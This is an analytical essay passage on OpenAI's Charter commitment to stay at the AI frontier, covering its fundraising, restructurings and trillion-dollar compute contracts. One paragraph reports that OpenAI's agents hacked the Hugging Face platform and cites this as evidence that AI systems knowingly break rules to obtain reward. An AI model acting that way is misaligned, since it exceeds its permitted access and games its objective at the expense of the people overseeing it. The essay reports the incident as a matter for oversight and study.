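OpenAI's *Our approach to AI safety* (2023), published shortly after the release of GPT-4, says that the company's best safety work had come from its most capable models because they follow instructions better and are easier to steer. This means that capable models are convenient to work on, which is a weaker claim than that some dangers appear only in them.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum present the stronger version of the argument before opposing it. In this version, researchers often cannot tell whether a result from a weak system will hold for a powerful one, and highly capable AI might eventually do safety research itself. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), an upcoming model called Astra showed signs in August 2026 of reaching the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the Preparedness Framework, the company's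 rules on dangerous capabilities. A group working only with older, weaker models could not have discovered this.

Other lessons come from users. OpenAI began giving developers access to its models in June 2020, and it later wrote that misuse often took different forms from those it had feared most. An AI company needs a widely used model to learn this, but the model doesn't have to be the best in the world.

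The knowledge route fails if lessons do not carry over to the next system, or if the developer moves on before it can use them. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* concedes that insights from earlier models are "useful but not definitive for future systems". Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that if development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to learn from each generation before a stronger model replaces it. A lab that pushes the frontier forward to study it may therefore know less at each stage. Help from better AI researchers could make up some of the loss, but nobody knows how much.

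They also argue, using a model by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, that test results are of little use to a developer that cannot act on them. In his model, AI development stays safe only while its systems' abilities remain within the range the developer knows how to handle. If tests show that the next system will exceed that range, the developer needs enough slack to hold back.

Outsiders with access could do much of this work. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated an incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. Rendall and colleagues cite METR's findings, alongside OpenAI's own report, as evidence that AI systems knowingly break rules in pursuit of reward. An outside investigator can study an agent's reasoning only if the developer shares the records or a law requires it to. That is a reason to want at least one frontier lab that shares its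 records voluntarily, though it doesn't have to be OpenAI. If the law required every lab to share them, this voluntary cooperation would not be necessary.

### Standing

In 2023, Altman explained how language models produce text in written testimony to the US Senate, which OpenAI published. He also described GPT-4, then the company's most advanced system. A developer can speak about such a model from direct experience. OpenAI wrote the same year that regulation was needed to make rigorous safety testing standard, and that it was working with governments on the form the regulation should take. In July 2026, Altman said he had discussed "the need to pace it as the models get more capable" with White House officials, according to Axios.

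A lab with standing among its rivals can influence them by example. OpenAI says its Preparedness Framework helped inspire a set of safety commitments that 16 leading labs signed at a global summit, though other labs may have had their own reasons to sign. For its example to influence rivals, they must see OpenAI as a peer whose practices are realistic for a company like theirs, but they don't have to see it as the leader.

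Being heard by officials does not help safety if a developer uses the opportunity for something else. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that OpenAI has argued against some regulation, including rules on the use of copyrighted material, saying it would harm the United States in a race with China. OpenAI's experience building AI makes its advice worth hearing, but its commercial interest gives officials a reason to discount it. This route to influence fails if officials cannot tell whether the advice reflects experience or commercial interest, or if competing labs give them different advice.

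People can also persuade others without building anything. Grace points out that early writers such as Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom convinced many people, herself included, to worry about advanced AI. She guesses that persuading the ten most relevant lab leaders would produce a decent slowdown. Writing workable rules is harder than persuading people that there is a problem, because it requires knowing what the newest systems can do and what precautions cost. Outside experts with good access to the models could supply much of that knowledge too, without the commercial interest.

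### Resources against slack

In 2017, Sutskever argued that influence over AGI depended on money and hardware. Good models attract customers, investors and researchers, who make it possible to train better models. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) reports that by 2024 OpenAI was spending an estimated $5 billion or more a year on research and development, roughly one and a half times its revenue. Investors covered the gap because they expected a very large market.

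Investors did not require a company to be in first place. By Trout's figures, xAI, Musk's much smaller AI company, was valued at $80 billion in March 2025, when its revenue was running at about $100 million a year. Outside access to another company's model is no substitute for a place at the frontier when it comes to raising money, because permission to test a model does not pay for a data centre.

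Resources give a developer influence over AGI only when it spends them on something that matters for AGI, such as safety research. This route fails if the people who supply the resources gain a say over how the developer uses them. Investors can gain that say, and so can staff. Trout recalls that more than 700 OpenAI employees threatened to leave for Microsoft when the nonprofit's board tried to remove Altman in 2023. The employees OpenAI had attracted thus had great leverage over the board responsible for its mission.

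A technical lead gives a developer time for safety work. A developer six months ahead of its nearest rival can spend up to six months on precautions without falling behind. OpenAI worked on GPT-4's safety for more than six months between training and release, and said in 2023 that later systems might need longer. It added that developers and policymakers would therefore have to govern AI worldwide "so no one cuts corners to get ahead". In other words, OpenAI could not count on having enough time for safety work unless its rivals also took time for it.

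Resources and slack conflict because a developer cannot use the same lead for both. Suppose a developer with a six-month lead spends four months on testing. It then launches only two months ahead, and its rivals have had four more months to win over customers. Investors who paid for rapid growth see less of it, so the next round of funding buys less compute and the next lead is shorter. If the developer launches immediately instead, it keeps the customers but does not use its lead to improve safety.

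Precautions also use up compute directly. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold. It estimated that its new monitoring used about 20% as much compute as the activity it monitored, and said its new security standards brought "great cost and delays to frontier research." Fortune reported on similar decisions at OpenAI and Anthropic, and described the two companies as competing to appear more attentive to safety without slowing so much that customers left for a more capable rival.

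OpenAI has written that basic safety research makes its systems more useful commercially. Trout gives the example of hallucinations, the false statements that AI models present as fact. A company that eliminated them would gain a large advantage. But he argues that competition gives labs much less reason to study rare catastrophes, because that work does little to attract customers. Developers most need slack to work on these dangers, but the market is least likely to reward them for using it that way.

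A lead may also be shorter than it looks. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that catching up is easier than advancing the frontier, because rivals can train their systems on the leader's outputs or steal its model. Grace considers it plausible that a developer that can slow down only for a limited time should wait to do so until systems are more dangerous and safety research is more productive, but the developer may have lost its lead by then.

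Developers could also get time by all slowing down together. In Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), the former OpenAI board member Helen Toner describes pacing as labs giving themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, whether by choice or because they have to. If every lab had to meet the same standards, a developer would no longer need a lead to have time to be careful. A defender of building at the frontier can answer that governments are more likely to adopt such rules when a frontier developer asks for them. That argument depends on the developer's standing with governments, which requires only being near the front.

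### Control

The Charter's promise about influence over AGI's deployment assumes OpenAI would have some. Whoever builds AGI first decides, at least initially, who may use it, for what, and under which restrictions. Trout thinks it reasonable to assume that AI company leaders believe winning the race amounts to deciding humanity's fate. He offers this to explain their behavior and leaves open whether they are right.

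Being first may bring less control than expected. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine AI progress as a series of numbered levels. A developer at level 30 might be able to dominate one at level 15, but quite possibly not one at level 29. Rivals only slightly behind would soon make their own decisions about deployment. Governments might not leave the matter to a company either. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think a country facing domination by a rival's AI could resort to sabotage or even missile strikes on data centres.

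The route fails if the developer cannot control what it has built. Grace argues that if superhuman systems will pursue unacceptable goals of their own, the values of the people who switch them on matter very little. She suspects people overrate the benefit of having someone who shares their values in charge, although she would "still pay a lot to be in the room to try".

Altman now describes a different use for control. He wrote in April 2026 that democratic processes, not labs alone, should settle key decisions about AI. A company following that principle would win the power to decide about AGI and then share that power with the public, which requires a great deal of trust in the company. Laws on how any developer may deploy AGI could achieve much the same without that trust, if governments could enforce them on whichever developer reached AGI first.

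OpenAI did not treat its own control as essential in 2018, since the stop-and-assist clause could leave the first deployment of AGI to another project. In that case, OpenAI could offer the other project its researchers, its compute and whatever it had learned about safety. It would have more of all three if it had stayed near the frontier, even if it had never led.

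## Raising capital: the clause in OpenAI's case for changing its structure

Staying near the frontier is expensive, and OpenAI has twice changed its structure to pay for it. In 2019 it created a company that could take investors' money, and in 2025 it removed the limit on what those investors could earn. Both times, it argued that a frontier lab needs ever more compute, that donors cannot pay for it, and that investors will pay only if they can expect a return. If OpenAI "must be on the cutting edge", as the technical leadership clause says, this argument implies that it must also raise more money. OpenAI usually made this case without mentioning the clause. The exception is a letter that its lawyers sent to California's Attorney General in May 2025.

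### From compute to capital

About a month after publishing its Charter, OpenAI estimated in *AI and compute* (2018) that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, growing more than 300,000-fold. If compute had doubled every two years, the traditional pace for computer chips, it would have grown sevenfold.

In the full analysis, *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, OpenAI attributed the growth mainly to researchers who kept finding ways to use more chips at once and were "willing to pay the economic cost of doing so". OpenAI thought the largest runs still used hardware costing only single-digit millions of dollars, which left developers much room to spend more.

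OpenAI also acknowledged that researchers still made important breakthroughs with modest compute. One example was the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind OpenAI's own GPT models. By OpenAI's estimates, that work used roughly 1/900 of the compute behind one large translation system of the period. So compute was more clearly necessary for exploiting a good idea than for having one. The lessons OpenAI drew in 2018 were about policy, above all that work on safety and misuse should start at once, and it did not argue that it needed investors.

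OpenAI made that argument on 11 March 2019, when it announced a new company, OpenAI LP (OpenAI, 2019). It wrote that the most dramatic AI systems used the most compute, so it had "decided to scale much faster than we'd planned" and would have to invest billions of dollars in the coming years. In 2017 it had spent $7.9 million on cloud computing, according to tax filings cited by AI Business (2019). OpenAI knew of no legal structure that would let it raise billions and still serve its mission. The founders had discussed a for-profit arm in 2017, and they now settled on a "capped-profit" company under the nonprofit's control. The first investors could earn up to 100 times what they put in, and anything beyond that would go to the nonprofit.

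OpenAI mentioned the Charter several times in the announcement, but only as a restraint on the new company. Investors and employees had to accept that the company's obligation to the Charter came before their returns. OpenAI also repeated that it was willing to merge with a value-aligned organisation to avoid a race, even if investors then got nothing. It did not cite the Charter's clause on technical leadership, though it used the same reasoning as that clause.

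However, OpenAI had made its task more expensive. It now said it would pursue its mission "primarily by attempting to build safe AGI". That meant finding the money for every stage of the work, including the final one, which a lab that only has to stay at the cutting edge can let others pay for.

Altman told a conference in October 2019 that OpenAI would need "more capital than any non-profit has ever raised, probably". Vanian (2019) pointed out in *OpenAI Will Need More Capital Than Any Non-Profit Has Ever Raised* that the charity United Way says it raises $4.6 billion every year. Donors can therefore give billions, but OpenAI wanted the money to build something that several experts thought was decades away. OpenAI also had higher costs than its rivals. Many corporate labs belonged to cloud computing companies and did not pay market rates for server time, as Kahn (2019) explained in *How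 OpenAI, Founded to Keep Powerful A.I. Out of Corporate Hands*.

Microsoft, which owned such a cloud business, invested $1 billion in July 2019. Its own motive was to compete with Google in AI research, according to Hürriyet Daily News. Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, later testified that OpenAI had told Microsoft that OpenAI's systems would become far more powerful with more data and computing resources. That was enough to interest an investor, even one that did not care whether being at the frontier would give OpenAI influence over AGI.

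Altman testified in May 2026 that a for-profit structure had been the only way to raise enough money to develop safe and powerful AI, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). It is hard to prove that this was the only way, because OpenAI never tried to raise billions in donations and had turned down a merger with Tesla. But the claim is plausible for an organisation determined to keep up with Google. The jury found that Musk had sued too late, so it never ruled on the merits of his case.

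### From capital to products

When Microsoft invested, OpenAI (2019) wrote that building a product was the most obvious way to cover its costs, "but that would mean changing our focus". It preferred to license some of its technology through Microsoft. Brockman told Kahn that the licences were meant to fund its work on AGI, and that OpenAI would refuse any that conflicted with its mission.

Eleven months later OpenAI began selling access to its models. OpenAI (2020) described selling products as one way to secure "enough funding to succeed". Its other reason was that working with customers would teach it what goes wrong when people use AI systems in the real world. This is the knowledge route to influence, and it would apply even if OpenAI did not need the revenue.

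OpenAI (2024) wrote more bluntly in a December blog post that, to raise more capital, it had to show that its technology could earn money well before AGI existed. "So we built our first product," it wrote. In March 2019 it had hoped to work out how to create a return "only once we've created safe AGI". Within about a year, investors' expectations had changed what the lab did, even though their profits were capped and a nonprofit was in charge.

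### "More capital than we'd imagined"

OpenAI wrote the December 2024 post to explain why its structure had to change again. It said that in 2019 it had estimated that building AGI would take on the order of $10 billion. Major companies were now investing hundreds of billions, and OpenAI wrote that these sums "show what it will really take for OpenAI to continue pursuing the mission". Investors who would provide that much money wanted ordinary shares, without the profit cap and other unusual terms. OpenAI therefore proposed that a public benefit corporation would run the business, while the nonprofit would keep a large shareholding and spend its money on health care, education and science.

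OpenAI used its rivals' spending to judge how much capital it needed, and did not calculate what its own research would cost. That makes sense only if the mission requires keeping up with those rivals. So this argument also depended on the clause's premise, although OpenAI did not cite it.

The plan would also have taken control of the frontier lab away from the charity. Miles Brundage, formerly OpenAI's head of AI policy, worried that a well-funded nonprofit would leave the business alongside it free to become a "normal company", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's pivot to "public benefit" model draws criticism from former executives* (2024). On 5 May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control.

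In his letter to employees that day, published by OpenAI (2025), Altman gave a different reason for raising money. He wrote that people wanted more AI than OpenAI could supply, and that making its services available to everyone required hundreds of billions of dollars and might eventually require trillions. This argument is about serving customers, and it would hold even if being at the frontier gave OpenAI no influence over AGI.

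### The letter to California's Attorney General

Ten days later OpenAI's lawyers returned to the Charter's reasoning. A group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations had petitioned Rob Bonta, California's Attorney General, to protect the charity's assets. OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) defended the planned restructuring and described the company's history as a search for enough money to stay competitive.

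They began with the mission and then quoted the technical leadership clause as far as "the cutting edge of AI capabilities". From there they argued that:

- OpenAI's founders had expected donations to be enough, but research soon identified compute as the key to progress towards AGI.
- OpenAI's need for compute then grew exponentially, and the cost grew with it. GPT-3, released in 2020, took more than 17,000 times the compute of GPT-1, released two years earlier.
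- By 2018 the board saw that this cost threatened the mission, while companies with no charitable purpose were pouring billions into AGI.
- Without more capital for compute and staff, far richer firms "with no commitment to developing safe and socially beneficial AI" would overtake OpenAI. The board therefore created the capped-profit company.
- Partnerships, including Microsoft's supercomputers and billions in funding, enabled OpenAI "to remain in the vanguard of AI capabilities".
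- The same pressures had since intensified. Musk had raised more than $12 billion for xAI, Meta planned to spend up to $65 billion that year, and Google had committed $75 billion.
- Many potential investors had declined to put money into OpenAI because of its structure, and those who did invest had made their money conditional on changing it.

The letter's best evidence that the structure itself was an obstacle is its point about investors. The GPT-3 comparison is weaker than it looks. At the rate OpenAI measured in 2018, the largest training runs would have grown about 130-fold in two years. OpenAI's language models grew far faster because GPT-1 was small and the company chose to scale up, so the figure mostly reflects OpenAI's own growing ambitions. GPT-3 also came out after the 2019 change, so it shows what the new money bought and cannot have persuaded the board in 2018.

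The lawyers added that the costs of developing GPT-3 ran "into the billions of dollars". That is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's own figures. The donations, computing credits and investments listed in its December 2024 post add up to about $1.3 billion through the end of 2019. Perhaps the lawyers were counting much more than the development of that one model.

They also ended their quotation from the clause early, leaving out OpenAI's statement that policy and safety advocacy alone are insufficient. They may have been saving space, and they told Bonta in a footnote where to find the full text. Including the statement would even have helped them in one respect, since in it OpenAI dismisses a much cheaper way of pursuing the mission.

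Still, the shortened sentence makes a different argument. In the full sentence, OpenAI wants capability because advocacy alone is not enough, so a reader can ask how much policy and safety work the capability supports, and whether a mix with less spending on models would be enough. The shortened sentence leaves only the question of whether OpenAI can afford to stay at the cutting edge. An official who had read the whole clause might also have asked why advocacy would be insufficient, which the lawyers did not try to show.

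They altered the mission in a similar way. They first described it as ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, but when they discussed the board's worries about cost, they described it as a mission "to build AGI that benefits all of humanity". If OpenAI's purpose is to build AGI, it has to be at the frontier, and the clause adds almost nothing. The clause matters only under the Charter's broader mission, which OpenAI could fulfil by helping someone else.

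### An argument with no stopping point

OpenAI completed the restructuring on 28 October 2025. Bret Taylor, the board's chair, wrote in *Built to benefit everyone* (2025) that the change gave OpenAI "the ability to keep pushing the frontier of AI". Five months later, OpenAI (2026) announced that it had raised $122 billion, which it said gave it the resources "to continue to lead". The nonprofit was still in control, so the plan of December 2024 had conceded more than investors turned out to require. But the profit cap was gone, so the fundraising cannot show whether investors would have accepted a cap.

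The argument sets no limit on how much OpenAI needs to raise. A lab that must keep up has to spend roughly what its fastest rivals spend, and if they reason in the same way, each lab's spending gives the others a reason to spend more. OpenAI's estimates have risen accordingly. In 2017 Sutskever expected AGI to need less than $10 billion of hardware. At the 2026 trial, Brockman testified that OpenAI planned to spend $50 billion on computing that year alone, according to Fox 10 Phoenix's *Elon Musk sought $80B for Mars colonization, OpenAI president says in trial*. The increase does not reflect research costs alone, since OpenAI now serves hundreds of millions of users, but OpenAI's revenue of $2 billion a month would cover only about half of the planned spending. OpenAI had signed contracts for chips and data centres before the trial.

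OpenAI has described both halves of this loop. In December 2024 it said its own progress had helped create "vibrant" competition, and in the next paragraph it cited its competitors' spending as the reason it needed more capital. Brockman has since talked about winning rather than just keeping up, though the clause does not require OpenAI to win. According to Big Technology's *Greg Brockman On OpenAI’s Plan To Win*, he suggested that if the leading labs' models keep improving at a similar pace, the lab with the most compute will win in the end.

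Another criticism, from the AI Now Institute (2024), is that OpenAI had no business model before its first hit products, and that its leaders instead pointed investors and the public to the pursuit of AGI, expecting profits to follow. This criticism is somewhat weaker now that OpenAI has a large business. But as long as AGI remains a future goal, OpenAI can cite it to justify raising more money, whatever the last round achieved.

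OpenAI answers in the letter to Bonta that if it cannot compete, AGI may end up in the hands of a few people and companies that are not focused on the public interest. This argument has some merit. Google and Meta would not cut their budgets if OpenAI stopped raising money, and OpenAI would lose whatever influence its position gives it. On this view, the lack of a stopping point comes from the market, and one company cannot change it by spending less.

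The answer depends on OpenAI being better for the public than whoever would overtake it, and OpenAI has been inconsistent about its rivals. In December 2024 it hoped that its leadership would "inspire other organizations to advance the mission too", and in May 2025 Altman welcomed "a world of many great AGI companies". Ten days later the lawyers treated competing companies as a threat to the mission. They named xAI, Meta and Google but not Anthropic, which is much harder to portray as indifferent to safety. If some of the labs that might overtake OpenAI would handle AGI about as carefully as it would, falling behind them would harm the public far less.

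Raising the money can also make OpenAI more like the firms it warns about. Critics of the restructuring wrote in Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) that they were saddened to see OpenAI's commercial goals "elevated from means to end". They still thought the final arrangement much better than the December 2024 plan, partly because directors must put the mission ahead of shareholders in decisions about safety and security.

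The Charter contains one stopping point, the stop-and-assist clause. OpenAI restated it when it first sought investors in 2019, but left it out of both the December 2024 post and the letter to Bonta. The clause survived because of an October 2025 agreement with the California Attorney General (2025), which requires the new company to publish the Charter, including both the clause on keeping up and the one on when to stop. Not For Private Gain welcomed this, but noted that the promise to stop competing is not in the company's certificate of incorporation, where it would have been legally binding.

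## The compute contracts of 2023–2025 and the reasons given for them

In 2025 OpenAI arranged to buy far more compute than it could pay for from its revenue or the capital it had raised. On 6 November, Altman wrote on X that the company was "looking at commitments of about $1.4 trillion over the next 8 years" (Bort 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI has $20B ARR and about $1.4 trillion*). He expected annualised revenue, which extends earnings from a recent period, often a month, to a full year, to be above $20 billion by the end of the year.

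Developers now describe large purchases of compute by the electrical power that the chips and their buildings draw, measured in gigawatts. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, one gigawatt could run a city the size of San Francisco. In autumn 2025 The Information put the cost of building a one-gigawatt data centre at around $50 billion.

### What OpenAI agreed to

| Date | Partner | Size | Term | Status when announced |
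|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2023 | Microsoft | Reported $10 billion, invested in OpenAI | Several years | Investment agreement |
| January 2025 | Stargate, a venture with SoftBank, Oracle and the Emirati fund MGX | $500 billion, 10 gigawatts | Four years | Stated plan, with $100 billion to start at once |
| March–September 2025 | CoreWeave | $22.4 billion | Several years | Signed contracts, partly cancellable |
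| July–September 2025 | Oracle | About $300 billion, 4.5 gigawatts | About five years from 2027 | Signed contract |
| 22 September 2025 | Nvidia | At least 10 gigawatts, with up to $100 billion invested in OpenAI | First gigawatt in late 2026 | Letter of intent |
| 6 October 2025 | AMD | 6 gigawatts | Several years | Signed agreement |
| 13 October 2025 | Broadcom | 10 gigawatts | Late 2026 to end of 2029 | Term sheet |
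| 28 October 2025 | Microsoft | $250 billion of cloud services | Undisclosed | Signed contract |
| 3 November 2025 | Amazon | $38 billion of cloud services | Seven years | Signed contract |

Microsoft's 2023 funding and Nvidia's $100 billion were investments in OpenAI, while the other dollar figures are planned spending by OpenAI or its Stargate venture. Nvidia and AMD design the chips that do most AI work. OpenAI (2025) also planned to make chips of its own design with Broadcom. In its AMD announcement, OpenAI (2025) said it expected the first gigawatt of AMD chips to start going into service in the second half of 2026.

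A letter of intent records what two companies hope to agree, and either can usually walk away. A term sheet settles the main points of a contract not yet written. Even with signed contracts, outsiders cannot tell how firmly they bind OpenAI. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026), from a small site that tracks AI contracts, counts $730.4 billion of signed OpenAI contracts as of November 2026. No public document shows whether OpenAI can cancel $688 billion of that. It can partly cancel the other $42.4 billion, owed to CoreWeave and the chip maker Cerebras. Anthropic had to disclose such terms when it listed on the stock market, and $441.7 billion of its contracts are marked non-cancellable. OpenAI, still private, has made no such filing.

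### How the sums overlap

Altman gave no breakdown of the $1.4 trillion in his post. He had used the figure nine days earlier, in a livestream on 28 October, as the estimated cost of 30 gigawatts of computing power, according to Storyboard18's *Sam Altman unveils $1.4 trillion AI expansion plan* (2025). A market summary, *OpenAI's goal*, lists the AMD, Broadcom, Nvidia and Oracle partnerships as part of the $1.4 trillion. Dividing the figure by 30 gives about $47 billion a gigawatt, close to the usual building cost, so it seems to be an estimate of what the planned capacity would cost to build rather than the total of signed contracts. The figure also stayed the same after OpenAI announced the $38 billion Amazon contract on 3 November, though rounding could explain that.

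Adding up the 2025 announcements gives a much larger number. The dollar amounts come to about $1.2 trillion. AMD and Broadcom came without prices, but 16 gigawatts at $50 billion each would add $800 billion, for a total near $2 trillion. Several parts of that total overlap:

- **Oracle and Stargate.** Oracle's 4.5 gigawatts are part of Stargate's 10, so its $300 billion is largely inside Stargate's $500 billion.
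- **Nvidia's investment.** The $100 billion was money for OpenAI to spend, so it is not a further cost.
- **Chips and buildings.** The chip deals cover hardware that has to stand in somebody's data centre. Oracle, for example, is installing Nvidia's systems at its campus in Shackelford County, Texas. Those systems count towards both Nvidia's gigawatts and Oracle's.

Without the Oracle and Nvidia sums, the total is about $1.6 trillion. If $200 billion of AMD or Broadcom chips are going into buildings already counted in that total, subtracting them gives Altman's figure. This is a rough reconstruction, and other combinations would also produce his figure.

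The chip deals made up most of the planned capacity. TrendForce's *OpenAI Ramps Up Global Compute Power with NVIDIA, AMD, and Broadcom* (2025) put the three deals at 26 gigawatts in total. Citi analysts thought OpenAI would have to spend more than $1 trillion within five years to deliver that capacity, according to an article Nenni reposted in *OpenAI would have to spend over $1 trillion*. The chip deals were also mostly the less binding agreements. AIStockWire's total for signed contracts with cloud providers is about half of the $1.4 trillion, even after a year of further deals.

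### $175 billion a year

Spread evenly over eight years, $1.4 trillion is $175 billion a year, almost nine times the $20 billion in annualised revenue that Altman expected at the end of 2025. OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, later said that annualised revenue had topped $20 billion in 2025, up from roughly $6 billion a year earlier (Fortune, 2026).

Revenue has since more than doubled. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*, put it at roughly $50 billion, annualised, at the end of November 2026, which lowers the ratio to 3.5.

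OpenAI has also changed its forecast several times. In February 2026 it gave investors a target of around $600 billion by 2030, which it presented as more moderate. A presentation from July had $856 billion for 2026 to 2030, according to Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*. Stan notes that the later figure covers infrastructure as well as computing power, so the two may not measure quite the same thing. By September Parekh had the forecast at roughly $750 billion. Assuming that each of the 2026 figures covers five years, they compare as follows:

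| Forecast | Spending per year | Annualised revenue at the time | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025: $1.4 trillion over eight years | $175 billion | About $20 billion | 8.8 |
| February 2026: $600 billion | $120 billion | Above $20 billion | Under 6 |
| July 2026: $856 billion | $171 billion | Above $40 billion | About 4 |
| September 2026: $750 billion | $150 billion | About $50 billion | 3 |

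The February target was lower than $1.4 trillion, but it also covered fewer years. At the original pace, five-eighths of the time would give $875 billion, so the July plan was almost back at that pace.

The spending is not spread evenly over the eight years. Brockman gave a figure of $50 billion for 2026. If 2026 was the first of the eight years, the other seven would have to average $193 billion. OpenAI is relying on revenue growth to pay for this. In February it forecast 2030 revenue of more than $280 billion, and in July it forecast $350 billion.

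When sales are rising fast, annualised revenue based on a company's best month is also much higher than its revenue for the whole year. When the investor Brad Gerstner asked Altman in October 2025 how OpenAI could commit $1.4 trillion, he cited a reported annual figure of $13 billion. "We’re doing well more revenue than that," Altman replied (Ma, 2025). Both could have been right if Gerstner's figure was for the whole year and Altman meant the annualised rate. The July presentation gave 2026 revenue as roughly $36 billion, well below the $50 billion annualised rate.

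### When the chip maker pays

OpenAI could sign for so much partly because its suppliers helped to pay. In supplier financing, a company that sells equipment also gives the buyer money, credit or a guarantee. Nvidia planned to invest its $100 billion in stages, as each gigawatt of its systems came into use. At $50 billion a gigawatt, a $10 billion investment would cover a fifth of the cost. Nvidia would receive a good part of that $50 billion as payment for chips, along with a stake in OpenAI.

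AMD gave OpenAI the right to buy up to 160 million AMD shares, about a tenth of the company, for a cent each. OpenAI gains this right in stages that depend on its purchases from AMD and on AMD's share price. If the deal goes well, OpenAI can sell the shares to help pay for the chips.

A supplier can also guarantee its customer's obligations, agreeing to pay if the customer doesn't. In August 2026 OpenAI leased a data-centre campus in Ohio from SB Energy, a company backed by SoftBank. *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy* (Deutscher, 2026) gives the capacity as 10 gigawatts, though other coverage gives 8. *Nvidia scales back financing guarantee for OpenAI data center* (Patrizio, 2026) reported that Nvidia had considered a guarantee of as much as $250 billion for the project and cut this to less than $120 billion.

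A sensible argument for these arrangements is that a chip maker understands the product better than a bank does and has more to gain if the customer succeeds. Nvidia also had a reason to keep OpenAI close, because OpenAI was designing chips with Broadcom that could replace some of Nvidia's.

Critics call the financing circular. Tech Times' *NVIDIA OpenAI Investment Shrinks From $100B to $30B* (2026) treats circular financing as the real legacy of the Nvidia deal. When a supplier funds its own customer, its sales are weaker evidence that anyone else wants the product. Nvidia would also lose both a large buyer and the value of its stake if OpenAI failed. Makers of telephone equipment lent to their customers in the late 1990s and took heavy losses when many of those customers went bankrupt.

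Supplier financing also weakens a check on the technical leadership clause. A lab that pays for compute out of revenue can grow only as fast as people find its products useful, but supplier funding lets a lab grow faster, as long as the suppliers expect the spending to continue. Those suppliers profit from selling chips whether or not the buyer gains any influence over AGI's safety.

### The reasons given

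OpenAI's leaders have offered at least five reasons for buying on this scale, and none of the statements below cites the Charter.

**Staying at the frontier.** In autumn 2025 Altman told his staff that OpenAI was "in a compute competition against better-resourced companies" and that "We must maintain our lead". The Information, which reported the message, took him to mean Google and Meta. He was then aiming for 250 gigawatts within eight years, which would cost $12.5 trillion at current prices. Of the five reasons, this one is closest to the clause's reasoning, though Altman wanted a lead and not just a place at the cutting edge. He does not say in the quoted lines what the lead was for. He could have wanted it for influence over AGI, but a company interested only in market share would want one too.

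A spokesman said in November 2025 that OpenAI was investing in compute because "demand for AI exceeds available compute supply today". He added that every dollar the company invested in infrastructure went to serving the people and businesses that rely on ChatGPT. That account is incomplete, because Fortune (2025), which carried the remark, also reported that OpenAI was spending almost $100 billion on backup data-centre capacity for unforeseen demand "from future products and research". Training new models also takes compute, and it serves users only indirectly. The shortage was real, though, and Altman had already cited it in May 2025 as a reason for raising money.

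One reason Altman gave for building more compute was cheap access to AI for everyone. In a September 2025 blog post, he wrote that 10 gigawatts might be enough for AI to find a cure for cancer or to tutor every student on Earth, and that with too little compute, the world would have to choose between them. He proposed a "factory" that could add a gigawatt of capacity every week. By late October, he hoped to cut the cost to $20 billion a gigawatt, less than half the going rate. At that price, a gigawatt a week would cost about $1 trillion a year.

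One reason OpenAI gave was competition with China. When it announced Stargate in January 2025, it promised to "secure American leadership in AI". In a letter to the White House that October, it said that China had added 429 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024 and the United States 51, and asked for a national effort to build more. This is an argument for having the compute in America, whether OpenAI or Google owns it.

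In his 6 November post, Altman argued that OpenAI was more likely to end up with too little computing power than too much, and that too little would do more damage. The post came during an uproar over whether OpenAI wanted the government to back its borrowing, which he denied. He said OpenAI was already limiting how much people could use its products and holding back features. It had to order early because data centres take years to build, and if it ended up with too much capacity, it could sell some to other companies.

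Whether it is worse to buy too much compute or too little depends on how fixed the payments are and how easily somebody else could use the chips. OpenAI could easily sell spare capacity during a shortage, but if demand for AI fell generally, other companies would be selling too. OpenAI's forecasts have not been reliable enough to rule this out. Estrada (2026) reported in *OpenAI is ‘strongly positioned,’ says Wedbush’s Dan Ives* that by April 2026 the company had missed several monthly revenue targets and its goal of a billion weekly ChatGPT users by the end of 2025.

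In his principles of April 2026, Altman justified "buying huge amounts of compute" by appealing to universal prosperity rather than technical leadership. This was the "cheap access" reason from September 2025, now presented as a company principle. He again tied it to cost, arguing that the world needs new technology to make AI infrastructure much cheaper.

Universal prosperity is a reason for the world to have a lot of compute, but a much weaker reason for OpenAI to own it, since people would benefit just as much from cheap AI sold by Google or Anthropic. The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles that double as justification* says of the same text that Altman wants to spread power over AI but does not consider a market with many competing providers. Giving everyone access through OpenAI can then count as spreading power, even though OpenAI remains at the centre.

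A company can hold all five reasons at once, but they imply different points at which it would stop buying compute. If it were buying to meet demand, it would stop when customers had enough, and if it were buying for the sake of prosperity, it would stop when AI was cheap. If it were buying to keep a lead, it would stop only when its rivals did. If Altman's message to his staff reflects how OpenAI decided how much compute to buy, competition mattered more to the size of the contracts than the public explanations suggest.

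### The compute overhang

In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, a February 2023 essay, Altman said he thought it would be safest for AGI to arrive early and for AI to improve slowly afterwards. One of his reasons was that starting early would leave "less of a compute overhang", a stock of unused computing power that could make progress jump suddenly once developers put it to work.

If every lab stopped training larger models for five years while factories kept making better and cheaper chips, the labs could use all the accumulated hardware at once when they resumed. The next model might be far more capable than the last, and nobody would have seen the stages in between. If the labs had used the chips as they appeared, the same progress would have come in smaller steps, with time to find and fix problems at each one. On this view, a careful lab should build early, for a reason that the Charter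 does not contain.

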